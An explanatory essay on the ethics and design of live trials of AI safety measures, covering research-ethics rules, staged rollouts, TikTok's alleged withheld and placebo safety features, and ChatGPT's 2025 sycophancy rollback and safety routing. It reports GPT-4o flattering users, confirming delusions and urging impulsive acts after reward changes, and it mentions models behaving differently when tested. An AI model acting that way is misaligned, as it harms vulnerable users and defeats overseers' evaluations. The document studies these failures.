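# Governing field trials of experimental AI safety techniques on deployed systems

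## What research ethics asks of an experiment, and what a live AI safety trial is

A field trial of an AI safety technique is a planned test of a protective measure on a system that people are already using. The measure might be a training method, a filter, a monitoring program or a human supervisor. The developer records the results and usually compares them with those from a control group of users or conversations without the measure. There appears to be no established framework written for these trials, but medicine and psychology have long-standing rules about what experimenters owe participants, and those rules are the obvious place to start.

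Suppose a company runs a chat assistant. Its engineers have built a monitor, a second program that reads each conversation and blocks any reply it scores as dangerous. They turn it on for a randomly chosen 1% of users and tell nobody. The engineers would call this a rollout or an A/B test (a company's randomised comparison of two versions of a product on its own users), while a medical researcher would call it a randomised trial without consent. Much of the difficulty in governing such trials arises because both descriptions are accurate.

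### Why the laboratory does not settle it

The engineers will have tested the monitor on stored conversations before using it on live ones. In an invented example, it flagged 950 of 1,000 dangerous conversations and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones, so 99% of its flags were right. The same monitor then runs on a million live conversations a day, of which one in 10,000 is dangerous. If its error rates stay the same, it catches 95 of the 100 dangerous conversations and interrupts about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags are now right, a problem common to all detectors of rare events.

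The error rates will probably change in live use. Real users write in languages and at lengths that the test set lacked. People who meet a blocked reply rephrase, give up or switch to another product, and old conversations cannot contain those reactions. Someone in distress may feel rejected by the block. The assistant may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

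Software teams therefore tend to approach real use in stages. In an offline test, the monitor runs on stored conversations, so its mistakes affect no one. In a shadow deployment, it reads live conversations and records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. The team learns how often the monitor raises false alarms in real use, but not how people respond to being blocked. It also ends up with a log of conversations that its own tool scored as dangerous and nobody acted on, which puts the team in an awkward position. A small rollout then lets the monitor block conversations for a small share of users. This is the first stage at which it can help or harm anyone. If the results look good, the team moves to full release, often by increasing the share of users in several steps.

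A small rollout protects people by exposing few of them, but this also means researchers learn slowly. If a system handles a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, a 1% rollout covers 10,000 conversations a day, including one dangerous one on average. After 30 days the monitored group will have had about 30 dangerous conversations, enough to see whether the monitor catches most of them. A side effect that occurs once in a million conversations will probably not appear. Even if no side effect appears in the month's 300,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100,000, because the upper 95% confidence limit after no events in *n* independent trials is roughly 3/*n*.

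A staged rollout is a trial only when the team assigns users at random, decides beforehand which outcomes to measure, and compares the groups. A team that skips these steps mostly learns whether the system crashed.

### The Belmont principles

In the United States, the ethics of such comparisons goes back to a national commission that Congress set up in 1974. *The Belmont Report*, which the commission published in 1979, rests on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. The duty to obtain consent follows from this principle. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms, which in practice requires assessing risk. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, so it governs how subjects are chosen.

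The commission cited the Tuskegee study as an example of injustice. Researchers followed untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and kept effective treatment from them long after it was generally available. A safety trial can also do harm by withholding a technique from its control group.

The commission did not assume that leaving practices untested was the safe choice. It wrote that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and that people may face some risk while investigators find out. Research can also reveal that routine practices are dangerous. The commission wanted radically new procedures to be formally studied early on. By that standard, a company does not clearly protect its users by shipping its monitor to everyone on the first day with no comparison group, even though this avoids running an experiment.

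The Belmont Report asks reviewers assessing risk to separate the probability of a harm from its severity, check the investigators' estimates against known facts, and consider whether the study needs human subjects at all. To address that last question, a team should learn whatever it can from offline tests and shadow deployments before exposing users to an experimental technique. The report expressly declines to make policy for social experiments because their problems may differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research, so applying it to a chat product is an extension of it.

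### What the Common Rule defines

The Common Rule, so named because many federal agencies share it, is the binding version of these ideas. It dates to 1991, and HHS and 15 other departments and agencies published a large revision in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)*, 2026).

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator either obtains information through intervention or interaction and then uses it, or handles private information that identifies the person. Under the same text, risk is minimal when the probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort are no greater than those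 people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

Under the same text, an intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes. Blocking a reply appears to fit that description, so if the company is doing research, the users in its 1% are probably human subjects. A shadow deployment involves no intervention, so it would count as human subjects research only if it used identifiable private information. Even then, an exemption for secondary research may apply, provided the investigators record the data so that nobody can readily tell whose it is, contact no one and do not try to re-identify anyone.

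Whether the live trial stays within minimal risk is harder to judge. The worst outcome for nearly everyone is an irritating refusal, but a wrongly blocked reply could seriously harm a user in a suicidal crisis, and the definition of minimal risk covers severity as well as probability. Reviewers are to count only the risks that come from the research, not those people would face anyway. If no monitor existed before the trial, the 99% in the control group are no worse off than before. If the company switches off an existing monitor to create a control group, the trial causes the added risk.

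### Consent, and when a committee may waive it

Informed consent is voluntary agreement to take part, given by someone who knows the purpose, the risks and the right to leave. Section 46.116 of Title 45 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires the investigator to tell people that the study is research, what it is for, how long their part will last, what will happen and which procedures are experimental. The investigator must also explain foreseeable risks, expected benefits, alternatives that might suit them better, confidentiality, what may later happen to their data, and whom to contact. People must be told that they can refuse or leave without penalty and, where the risk is more than minimal, whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries. The key points must come first and be concise, and no wording may appear to waive a person's legal rights.

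A company's terms of service meet very little of this. Users accept them before any particular study exists, and few read them. The Belmont commission stressed that consent also depends on comprehension, which hurried or disorganised information can prevent.

A developer may object that telling people about a monitor spoils the test, because some of them will start probing it. The commission anticipated this kind of problem and accepted incomplete disclosure if it is truly necessary to the aims of the research, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and the investigators have an adequate plan to debrief people, when appropriate, and to share the results with them. It also warned against confusing disclosure that would invalidate a study with disclosure that would merely inconvenience the investigator. In the running example, the company could tell users that it is testing a safety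 feature without revealing what triggers it, which would address most of the scientific concern.

A review committee can also waive consent altogether. Under the Code of Federal Regulations it must find and document that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the investigators could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do without it in that form;
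- the waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare;
- whenever appropriate, people will receive further information afterwards.

Under the practicability condition, having many users is a weak reason for not asking their consent, because a company can show a message to 10,000 people at almost no cost. A better argument is that volunteers differ from other users. The users most likely to need a safety monitor may be the ones who decline it, and a trial on the rest would then provide little evidence about those who declined. A committee might or might not find this persuasive. The argument gives no reason to skip telling people afterwards, which is as cheap as asking them beforehand.

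### The committee

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Under HHS's text, it must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution, and nobody with a conflicting interest may take part in a review. The committee checks that the investigators have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the knowledge to be gained, that the choice of subjects is fair, and that there are adequate provisions for privacy. If a study needed review by the full committee, the committee reviews it again at least once a year, with some exceptions for work that has reached its final stages.

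Under the regulation, the committee should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what the research finds, such as effects on public policy. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, in *Institutional Review Board Approval*, a chapter of a US textbook on clinical trials, point out that AI systems can harm whole communities as well as individuals, and that this exclusion may keep committees from considering such harms. SACHRP, an advisory committee to HHS, had made a sharper criticism in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). It said that committees may count benefits to society at large but not the corresponding harms, which tilts the assessment in favor of AI research. For example, a committee reviewing a trial of a company's monitor would count the value of knowing that the monitor works, but not the chance that someone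 later uses it for surveillance.

### Equipoise, stopping and the public record

Assigning people by chance needs its own justification, since some of them will get the worse option. The usual justification is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which arm of the trial is better. Equipoise can exist even if the investigator has a hunch about the answer. Engineers generally believe in the monitor they have built, but many well-liked ideas fail when people use them. Equipoise depends on whether informed people would disagree after looking at the same evidence and weighing false alarms against harms prevented.

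It is hard to fault a company for comparing the monitor with no monitor while opinion is truly divided over which is better, since no ethicist would complain if it gave the monitor to everyone or to no one. That defense fails once the evidence shows that one option is worse, because the company is then knowingly giving some people the inferior option in order to measure how inferior it is.

That moment can come in the middle of a trial, so large or risky medical trials often have a safety monitoring board. This independent group sees the results for each arm as they arrive, usually while the investigators do not, and can recommend stopping the trial. The Common Rule requires only adequate provision for monitoring the data "when appropriate" and does not specify what form the monitoring should take.

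A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which the trial ends early. Fixing it in advance matters because stopping whenever a result looks significant produces more false positives. An analyst who tests once at the 5% level has a 5% chance of seeing a false difference. One who tests five times, at even intervals, and stops at the first significant result has a chance of about 14%. Checking a product dashboard every hour raises the chance much further. Trial statisticians therefore require stronger evidence at early looks, and they often accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than for stopping because of success. The company might decide beforehand to switch the monitor off if false blocks exceed a set rate, or if any user comes to serious harm after a false block.

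Adverse-event reporting supplies the facts for such decisions. In medicine, an adverse event is any harmful occurrence during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it, and investigators report serious ones quickly. Under the Common Rule, institutions need written procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others". The words "or others" cover bystanders, who are affected by a trial but neither take part in it nor use the system. A chat company would find this duty hard to meet with its ordinary records. Doctors see their patients again, but a chat log doesn't show harm that happens after the user closes the window.

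Finally, medical investigators register their trials, which product testers don't customarily do. Before the first participant joins, the investigators enter the design and main outcomes in a public database, so anyone can see whether they later swapped an outcome for a more flattering one or never reported the trial.

### Why most company testing falls outside

All of this applies to research, which the Belmont commission distinguished from practice. Practice covers interventions that are designed solely to help an individual and have a reasonable expectation of success. Research tests a hypothesis to produce general knowledge. Novelty alone does not turn practice into research, but any activity that contains an element of research should go to review.

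A company can say that its 1% test is meant to inform one decision about one product, not to produce general knowledge. This is often plausible, but it means that the same test looks more like research if the engineers plan to publish the results than if they plan to keep them secret, even though users' experience is identical. For safety techniques, this creates a perverse incentive to withhold results that would help other developers.

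SACHRP took a stricter view in 2022. It accepted that checking an algorithm is not research if the algorithm will only ever run on the original data. But it argued that building a tool for a broader community, or for data not yet collected, resembles developing a diagnostic test and deserves the same oversight. A monitor meant for future conversations would seem to fall into this second group. The committee also thought, however, that existing exemptions cover much AI research, and that most of the rest, largely work on existing data, would count as minimal risk and get a waiver of consent. Its opinion was advisory, and HHS has since dissolved the committee.

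An experiment's purpose seldom decides whether the Common Rule applies, because the rule covers only research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that uses its own money to experiment on its own users is normally not covered. When Facebook altered users' news feeds for an experiment, the editors of the journal *PNAS* acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Retraction Watch, that as a private company it had no obligation to follow the rule. Fiske and Hauser wrote in *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data* that people in commercial experiments have no protection "beyond typically unread use agreements". A single company can run many such experiments. *The Upworthy Research Archive* contains 32,487 from one US media company, whose headline writers did not need a committee's approval to run them.

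There are exceptions. Trials of medical products fall under separate Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, and state law may apply. Journals also typically require ethics review before they publish, according to *Exploring Ethics*, a paper on digital health companies. Many universities have also promised to apply the Common Rule to studies without federal money, by ticking a box on a form they file with HHS. This practice may become less common, because HHS's research-protection office announced in June 2025 that it planned to remove the box. It had taken no further step by January 2026, according to *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026), in Report on Research Compliance. Several former SACHRP members are now drafting a lighter form of review for minimal-risk studies outside federal rules. One of them said the group still wants a full committee to review anything riskier.

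AI researchers who do publish have often not reported ethics review, consent or payment of participants. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) used a language model to label every paper from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 and AAAI from 2021 to 2023. Roughly 9% had collected original data from people. Of those, 25.8% reported independent ethics review, 17.5% reported consent and 24.6% reported paying participants. These figures are dated and cover only what the papers reported, so some researchers may have obtained consent without mentioning it. Reporting was much more common at NeurIPS, where 53.6% of these papers reported ethics review and 43.8% reported consent, than at AAAI, where 9.9% and 2.6% did.

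## TikTok's withheld and placebo safety features

On 7 October 2026 a court unsealed allegations that TikTok had secretly experimented with safety features on its users. In one test the company allegedly withheld a protection from millions of people, and in three others it allegedly gave people a reset button that did nothing. The features acted on TikTok's recommendation algorithm, the AI system that chooses which videos each user sees.

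Letitia James, New York's attorney general, sued TikTok in 2024 under the state's consumer protection statutes, according to the summary in the New York Supreme Court's *People v. TikTok Inc* (2026). She added allegations about the experiments in an amended complaint on 31 August 2026, which Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* describes in detail. Some of the evidence comes from a confidential report that TikTok staff wrote in 2023 about one account in the withheld group. Bloomberg Businessweek obtained the report and described it in August 2026. TikTok broadly denies New York's allegations.

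### The protection that one user in ten did not get

In late 2021 TikTok developed a change to its algorithm to break up what it calls filter bubbles, in this case long runs of videos about depression, loneliness, self-harm or suicide. It began deploying the change in early 2022, but New York alleges that the company withheld it from about 10% of US users, an estimated 15 million people. TikTok staff called this a "backtest", a test in which a company gives a feature to nearly everyone but withholds it from a small random group to measure the effect of the launch.

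Because chance decides who is in the 10%, any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the protection. Analysts can look for differences in anything the company logs, such as how many distressing videos people see in a row or how often they open the app. The test also keeps users blind to their group without tricking them, because neither group has a button to press. But it can't detect effects on things the company doesn't record, such as a user's mood or what happens after they put the phone away.

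New York says the purpose was to find out whether interrupting repetitive content affected engagement. TikTok's report gives some support to this. It described the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics (quoted in Carville, 2026, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*). Two US senators have asked TikTok whether it also measured the protection's effect on what people saw.

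Measuring engagement usually requires far fewer than 15 million people. Suppose that half of TikTok's 150 million US users open the app on a given day. With a control group of 15 million, one day's data would probably be enough to detect a change of 0.04 percentage points in that share (at the conventional 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detection). A control group of 1.5 million would be enough to detect a change of 0.11 points, and one of about 80,000 a change of half a point. Nearly all of the 15 million were therefore included to make a business estimate more precise or to let analysts study small subgroups. After its 2023 review, TikTok recommended substantially shrinking the excluded group and shortening the time an account could stay in it.

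The two sides disagree about whether the control group was worse off. New York says TikTok gave these users an experience that was "less safe by design". Carville and Mekelburg's *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features* quotes a court filing in which TikTok confirmed that its tests may leave some traffic on "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users. TikTok may be right that these users were no less safe than in the month before the test, because they kept the feed they already had. But they lacked a protection that the company had already built and launched for the other 90% of users. Comparing the two groups seems fairer once a measure is in general use, because extending it to the remaining users would have taken little more than a change of setting.

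### A death in the control group

The control group included a 16-year-old from Long Island. TikTok assigned his account to the group on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide on 18 February.

TikTok reviewed the account in 2023, after questions from Bloomberg Businessweek. According to the senators' letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), the reviewers examined the 7,563 videos he had viewed in his last two weeks. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggle and that nearly 10% broke TikTok's rules. They also wrote that the filter-bubble protection had not taken effect on his account "by design".

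This is good evidence of what he saw and why one safeguard was off, but much weaker evidence of why he died. New York says the internal review linked TikTok's decision to withhold the protection with his exposure to repetitive harmful content, which is a claim about his feed rather than the cause of his death. Biometric Update cautions that the findings do not by themselves establish that TikTok caused his death. *Razkrili dokumente*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur, likewise says that nobody can prove from a person's behaviour on a social network that particular content caused a suicide.

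Even the claim about his feed is incomplete. The experiment could show how much the protection reduced such content on average, but not how it would have changed his feed. The videos that broke TikTok's rules also point to a different failure, since moderators should have removed them for everyone, including the 90% who had the protection.

The timing of the review is a problem whatever the cause. TikTok looked at this account about a year after the death, because a journalist asked. In a medical trial, investigators would have had to report the death promptly as a serious adverse event.

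### The reset button that did nothing

The placebo tests involved Algo Refresh, a feature TikTok introduced in March 2023 to let people reset their recommendations. New York alleges that TikTok put more than 19,000 users in a placebo group before the launch, more than 28,000 in April and more than 16,000 in May. These figures count placements, so one person may be counted more than once. The users pressed what looked like a working control and believed they had reset their feeds, but the algorithm kept working as before. The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment* reports that the groups included teenagers and children, and that TikTok staff called the tests "ghost" experiments.

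There is a technical reason to use a dummy button. People who ask for a reset are probably unhappier with their feeds than people who don't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Removing the button from a random group doesn't fully solve this, because analysts can't tell who in that group would have pressed it. A dummy button identifies them. It also separates the effect of the reset from the effect of expecting one. Drug trials use placebos for the same reason, since patients who expect to improve often report that they have.

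That second advantage would have mattered if TikTok had asked people whether their feeds felt better. The outcomes New York describes are time spent on TikTok and advertising revenue, so the tests mainly measured how much of each the company lost by doing what the user had asked.

A product manager who worked on digital well-being objected before the test that users might find it misleading. The manager wrote that the feature was supposed to give people transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that." A colleague replied that it was a common way to test products. That may well be true, but medical practice supports the manager's objection, because patients in a placebo-controlled drug trial normally agree to take part knowing that their pill may be a dummy.

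TikTok could have learned most of the same things honestly. When users pressed the button, it could have started the reset immediately for a random half and told the rest that theirs would begin in a week. Both groups would have consisted of people who had asked for a reset, and nobody would have been misled about their feed. The company would have lost only the ability to separate the effect of the reset from the effect of expecting one.

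Another method is to give everyone a working reset button and show a random group a prompt to use it. Suppose the prompt raises the share of people who reset from 2% to 6%, and average daily use across the prompted group falls by 0.1 minutes. Dividing 0.1 by the increase of 4 percentage points (0.04) gives a fall of 2.5 minutes a day for each person whom the prompt led to reset. This calculation assumes that the prompt affects time on the app only by causing resets. The method also requires a much larger sample, which TikTok can find more easily than most researchers can.

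New York also alleges that the working version reset recommendations for only 200 videos before the algorithm began using the person's history again. If so, a test of the real feature against the dummy compared a brief reset with no reset. TikTok has publicly replied that the allegations mischaracterise how Algo Refresh works and that, like most companies, it regularly tests features to learn how they perform in real use.

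### In court and in Congress

New York's case is still about deception. In May 2025 a judge let the counts proceed but struck some allegations unrelated to the experiments, as Mealey's reported in *Justice Denies TikTok Motion To Dismiss In New York Suit* (2025). TikTok has argued that the First Amendment and federal law protect it from the suit. Appeal judges seemed unconvinced at a hearing in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Doubt ‘Faceless’ TikTok Algorithm Is Protected Speech* (2026). If New York wins on deception, the court may never have to decide whether a company can openly withhold a protection.

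Courts elsewhere have gone further, but on other conduct. In September 2026, a Texas judge decided without a jury that TikTok was liable for intentionally misleading the public about its safety standards (Stan, 2026, *A Texas judge has found TikTok liable for misleading parents*). The ruling concerned content moderation and the "restricted mode" feature, according to Law360's *Texas Judge Finds TikTok Let Minors See Harmful Content*. On 25 November, an appeals court paused the upcoming trial in the case (Brewer, 2026, *Texas Appeals Court Delays TikTok Safety Trial*). TikTok also settled with Alabama in September for up to $300 million. The payment depends on most states reaching similar agreements, and at least 27 states have sued the company, according to The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials*.

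The senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to TikTok on 19 August with 13 questions. They asked who had approved the test that withheld protections, whether anyone had assessed its risks beforehand, how many minors were in it and what the results were. They also asked for every experiment since 2019 that had withheld or weakened a safety feature for a control group. TikTok did not give them the internal report, citing the pending litigation, according to *Razkrili dokumente*.

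Both senators sponsor the Kids Online Safety Act, which a Senate committee advanced on 5 August. It would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent mental health harms to minors, and Blackburn told Carville that this duty would help prevent similar experiments. A bill the House passed in June includes most of the Senate's text but omits the duty of care because of First Amendment concerns. Neither bill specifically regulates experiments, whereas the DETOUR bill would require consent for behavioural experiments on large platforms. A duty of care might even encourage testing, since companies would have to find out whether their precautions work.

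### The case for company experiments

Facebook faced a similar outcry in 2014, after Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in *PNAS* the results of an experiment on its users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook had altered the news feeds of 689,003 people, showing some fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote more negatively, but the effect was tiny, about one emotional word in a thousand. The researchers had not asked the users for permission and treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent.

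The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended the experiment. Facebook's algorithm already selected which posts people saw, and nobody knew how this affected them. Some people worried that cheerful posts made readers feel left out, and others worried that gloomy posts made readers gloomy. In Meyer's view, a company that changes everyone's feed without a comparison is also experimenting on its users, but learns nothing from it.

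She and her colleagues later studied the public's reaction in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (*PNAS*, 2019). They found that people often object to a randomised comparison of two options even when they would accept giving either one to everyone without testing it. One partial explanation was that people assume experts already know, or should know, what works.

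This argument has some force in TikTok's case, because breaking up clusters of sad videos might not be good for users. *Razkrili dokumente* describes evidence that exposure to suicide can increase the risk for some vulnerable people, while stories of people who came through a crisis can protect them. A crude filter might remove both kinds of video. If TikTok had released the protection to all 150 million US users at once, it could have had trouble telling whether the protection helped anyone. The senators were angry, but they accept in their letter that testing for effectiveness is common practice.

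### Where the defense stops

The word "unobjectionable" in Meyer's title is important because her argument works only when a company could defensibly give either version to everyone. A fake feed-reset button fails this test, because no company could defend giving it to all its users. It may also do harm, since someone who thinks the reset has worked may stop looking for other remedies, such as blocking accounts or leaving the app for a while.

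The withheld protection is a harder case, because leaving the old feed in place for everyone had been TikTok's normal practice until then. Whether withholding it was acceptable depends largely on what the company believed. Launching the protection to 90% of users suggests that TikTok had already decided the change was worth having, though a lopsided split is also a sensible way to keep a control group small. Equipoise has to mean uncertainty about what is better for the users. If TikTok was confident that the protection helped them and was unsure only about its effect on daily use, it lacked equipoise and left 15 million people without the protection to measure that effect.

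A company might answer that it needs to measure how much a safety feature hurts the business, because executives will drop the feature if they fear it is ruining the business. That is probably true of some executives. It justifies a rough estimate from a small group over a short period, perhaps with a notice telling users that some of them will get the feature later. It does not seem to justify a control group of 15 million people who don't know they are in one.

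The defense is even weaker when the subjects include children. Even the Common Rule, which did not bind TikTok, normally requires a parent's permission for research on children, along with the child's agreement when the child is old enough to give it. Excluding minors from every trial would have drawbacks, since they may be the people who most need the protection, and results from adults may not apply to them. But TikTok could have given the new feed to every known minor at launch and run the comparison only among adults, or recruited a smaller group of teenagers with their parents' permission.

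### Giving it to everyone in the end

A staggered rollout also uses chance, but only to decide who gets the protection first. Suppose TikTok divides its 150 million users into ten random waves and turns the protection on for one wave a week. In the first week, analysts can compare 15 million protected users with 135 million who are still waiting, and by the tenth week everyone is protected.

A staggered rollout treats the last wave better than a permanent control group would, but it can leave people unprotected for more time in total. If the waves wait from zero to nine weeks, users spend 675 million user-weeks without protection, compared with 135 million for a 10% control group that ends after nine weeks. Daily waves would reduce the total to about 96 million. A staggered rollout makes most sense when the company can't safely switch everyone over at once, for instance because a fault in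 the new algorithm might affect the whole country. The delay then exists anyway, and assigning places in the queue by lottery does users no extra harm. A company that could launch today but chooses to take ten weeks is still withholding the measure, from more people than a control group would but for less time.

The method also provides no long-term evidence, because no control group remains once the last wave joins. This is a drawback for a business that wants to know whether users gradually leave over a year. But the first few weeks may be enough to show whether a protection against acute distress reduces the number of harmful videos people see in a row.

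Drug trials often include a rescue rule, under which patients who get worse receive the active treatment. TikTok could have done something similar for users in the control group who were still waiting for the protection. It could have run the detection part silently on their feeds, as in a shadow deployment, and switched on the full protection for anyone whose feed passed a set limit. The groups would then differ less, so the trial would tend to understate the protection's effect. The number of early switches would also measure how often the old feed reached that limit.

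## ChatGPT in 2025: the sycophancy rollback and safety routing

TikTok's analysts wanted to know how a protection affected daily use. In April 2025, OpenAI treated similar numbers as evidence that a new version of ChatGPT was better for its users, but it had to withdraw that version within days. Five months later, it began routing emotional messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen. OpenAI called this routing a test, whereas it had released the April version as an ordinary product update. In both cases, it could learn the effects only by watching its users.

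### An update that tested well

The April update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The sycophancy arose in training, where OpenAI scores the model's responses to prompts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scoring uses several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

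A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If its share drops to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though neither signal has changed. Each signal may look sensible by itself. OpenAI had tested its changes separately, and each had seemed beneficial.

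The combined model then went through the usual pre-release checks. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and decided to launch the model.

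The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and gave a less forgiving account. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the model but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI's account doesn't mention return visits, but it lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure.

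OpenAI told users little about this. On 25 April, its *Model Release Notes* described better memory, stronger problem-solving in science and "subtle changes to the way it responds". The company later said it had not proactively announced the update because it had expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

### When harm raises the score

Ratings and return visits are proxy outcomes, which a company measures because it can't easily measure what it cares about. They are often useful. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But someone whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed may rate the answer highly and come back for more, so the harm itself can raise both measures.

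Suppose an A/B test gives the new model to 100,000 people. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 70 people in the test. If half of them would normally return the next day, and flattery brings back all 70, the return rate rises by 0.035 percentage points. That change would be easy to miss, and anyone who noticed it would see it as an improvement. A larger test would measure the increase more precisely but wouldn't correct that misreading.

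In research with OpenAI, the MIT Media Lab had already found that extended daily use of ChatGPT was associated with worse well-being. Heavy use may harm users, or unhappy people may use chatbots more. Either way, frequent return visits would be a poor sign that users are doing well. OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its release process.

A test for sycophancy, such as counting how often the model endorses a plainly bad plan, would have been a better proxy. It would still measure only the model's replies, not what happened to the people who read them. Researchers have to follow up with those people to find out, which takes weeks and normally requires their cooperation.

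An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it can't reveal a fault that both share. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that company leaders had been receiving strange emails since March, before the April update, from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Nine went to hospital and three died. Journalists' cases can't establish how often such crises happened or how much the chatbot contributed, and they can't all be attributed to one update.

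### Rolling back

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday its staff could see problems with the model's behavior. That night, to limit the damage, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback was quick, and it was possible because OpenAI had kept the old version and controlled every copy of the new one. But the update had already reached a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A rollback shortens people's exposure but doesn't undo what they did on the model's advice. It also restores the previous version's faults, and in this case that version had probably been part of the problem.

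*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is mainly about catastrophic risks, but much of its advice applies here: developers should set the triggers for a rollback in advance, decide who can order one, and arrange a fallback for people who depend on the system. OpenAI's accounts of the April rollback describe a judgment that staff made over a weekend and mention no preset threshold. OpenAI came closer to this advice in a smaller case in June, when it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Such monitoring would probably miss flattery, which breaks no content rule.

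O'Brien and colleagues also warned that withdrawing a model gets harder as users come to depend on it, and that companies have commercial reasons to hesitate. Both problems appeared in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers (Willison 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, update).

After the April failure, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, publish the known limitations of even minor updates, and block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The last promise gives expert testers a chance to stop a popular model, though OpenAI still decides whether to act on their concerns. The company also planned, "in some cases", an early testing phase that users could choose to join. This change comes closest to informed consent, though it has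 the usual weakness that volunteers differ from other users.

### Sending messages to another model

On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced a new safeguard in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). ChatGPT already had a router, which chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. OpenAI said the router would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Its tests had shown that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. The post also set out a 120-day programme of improvements, with advice from physicians and an expert council.

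Late on 25 September and early the next day, users noticed that ChatGPT was answering with a different model from the one they had selected, according to an update on the blog page *ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users* (2025). The screen still showed the selected model. By 28 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had explained that OpenAI had "started testing a new safety routing system", in a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025). The router judged each message separately, so the next message could go back to the selected model. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

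The scope had also grown from acute distress to what Turley called "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category. The Decoder described one user's technical analysis, which found that the router often redirected harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona. Other users reported similar results. This evidence is informal but fits Turley's description.

Many of the complaints came from paying customers, who could not turn routing off. One, quoted by Nield in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "a model picker that's now basically UI theater". Another asked about an opt-out on OpenAI's forum, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, and wrote that support staff had called the routing a test. Others welcomed the safeguard. Turley answered that OpenAI wanted to "learn from real-world use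 before a wider rollout", as quoted by Bellan (2025) in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*.

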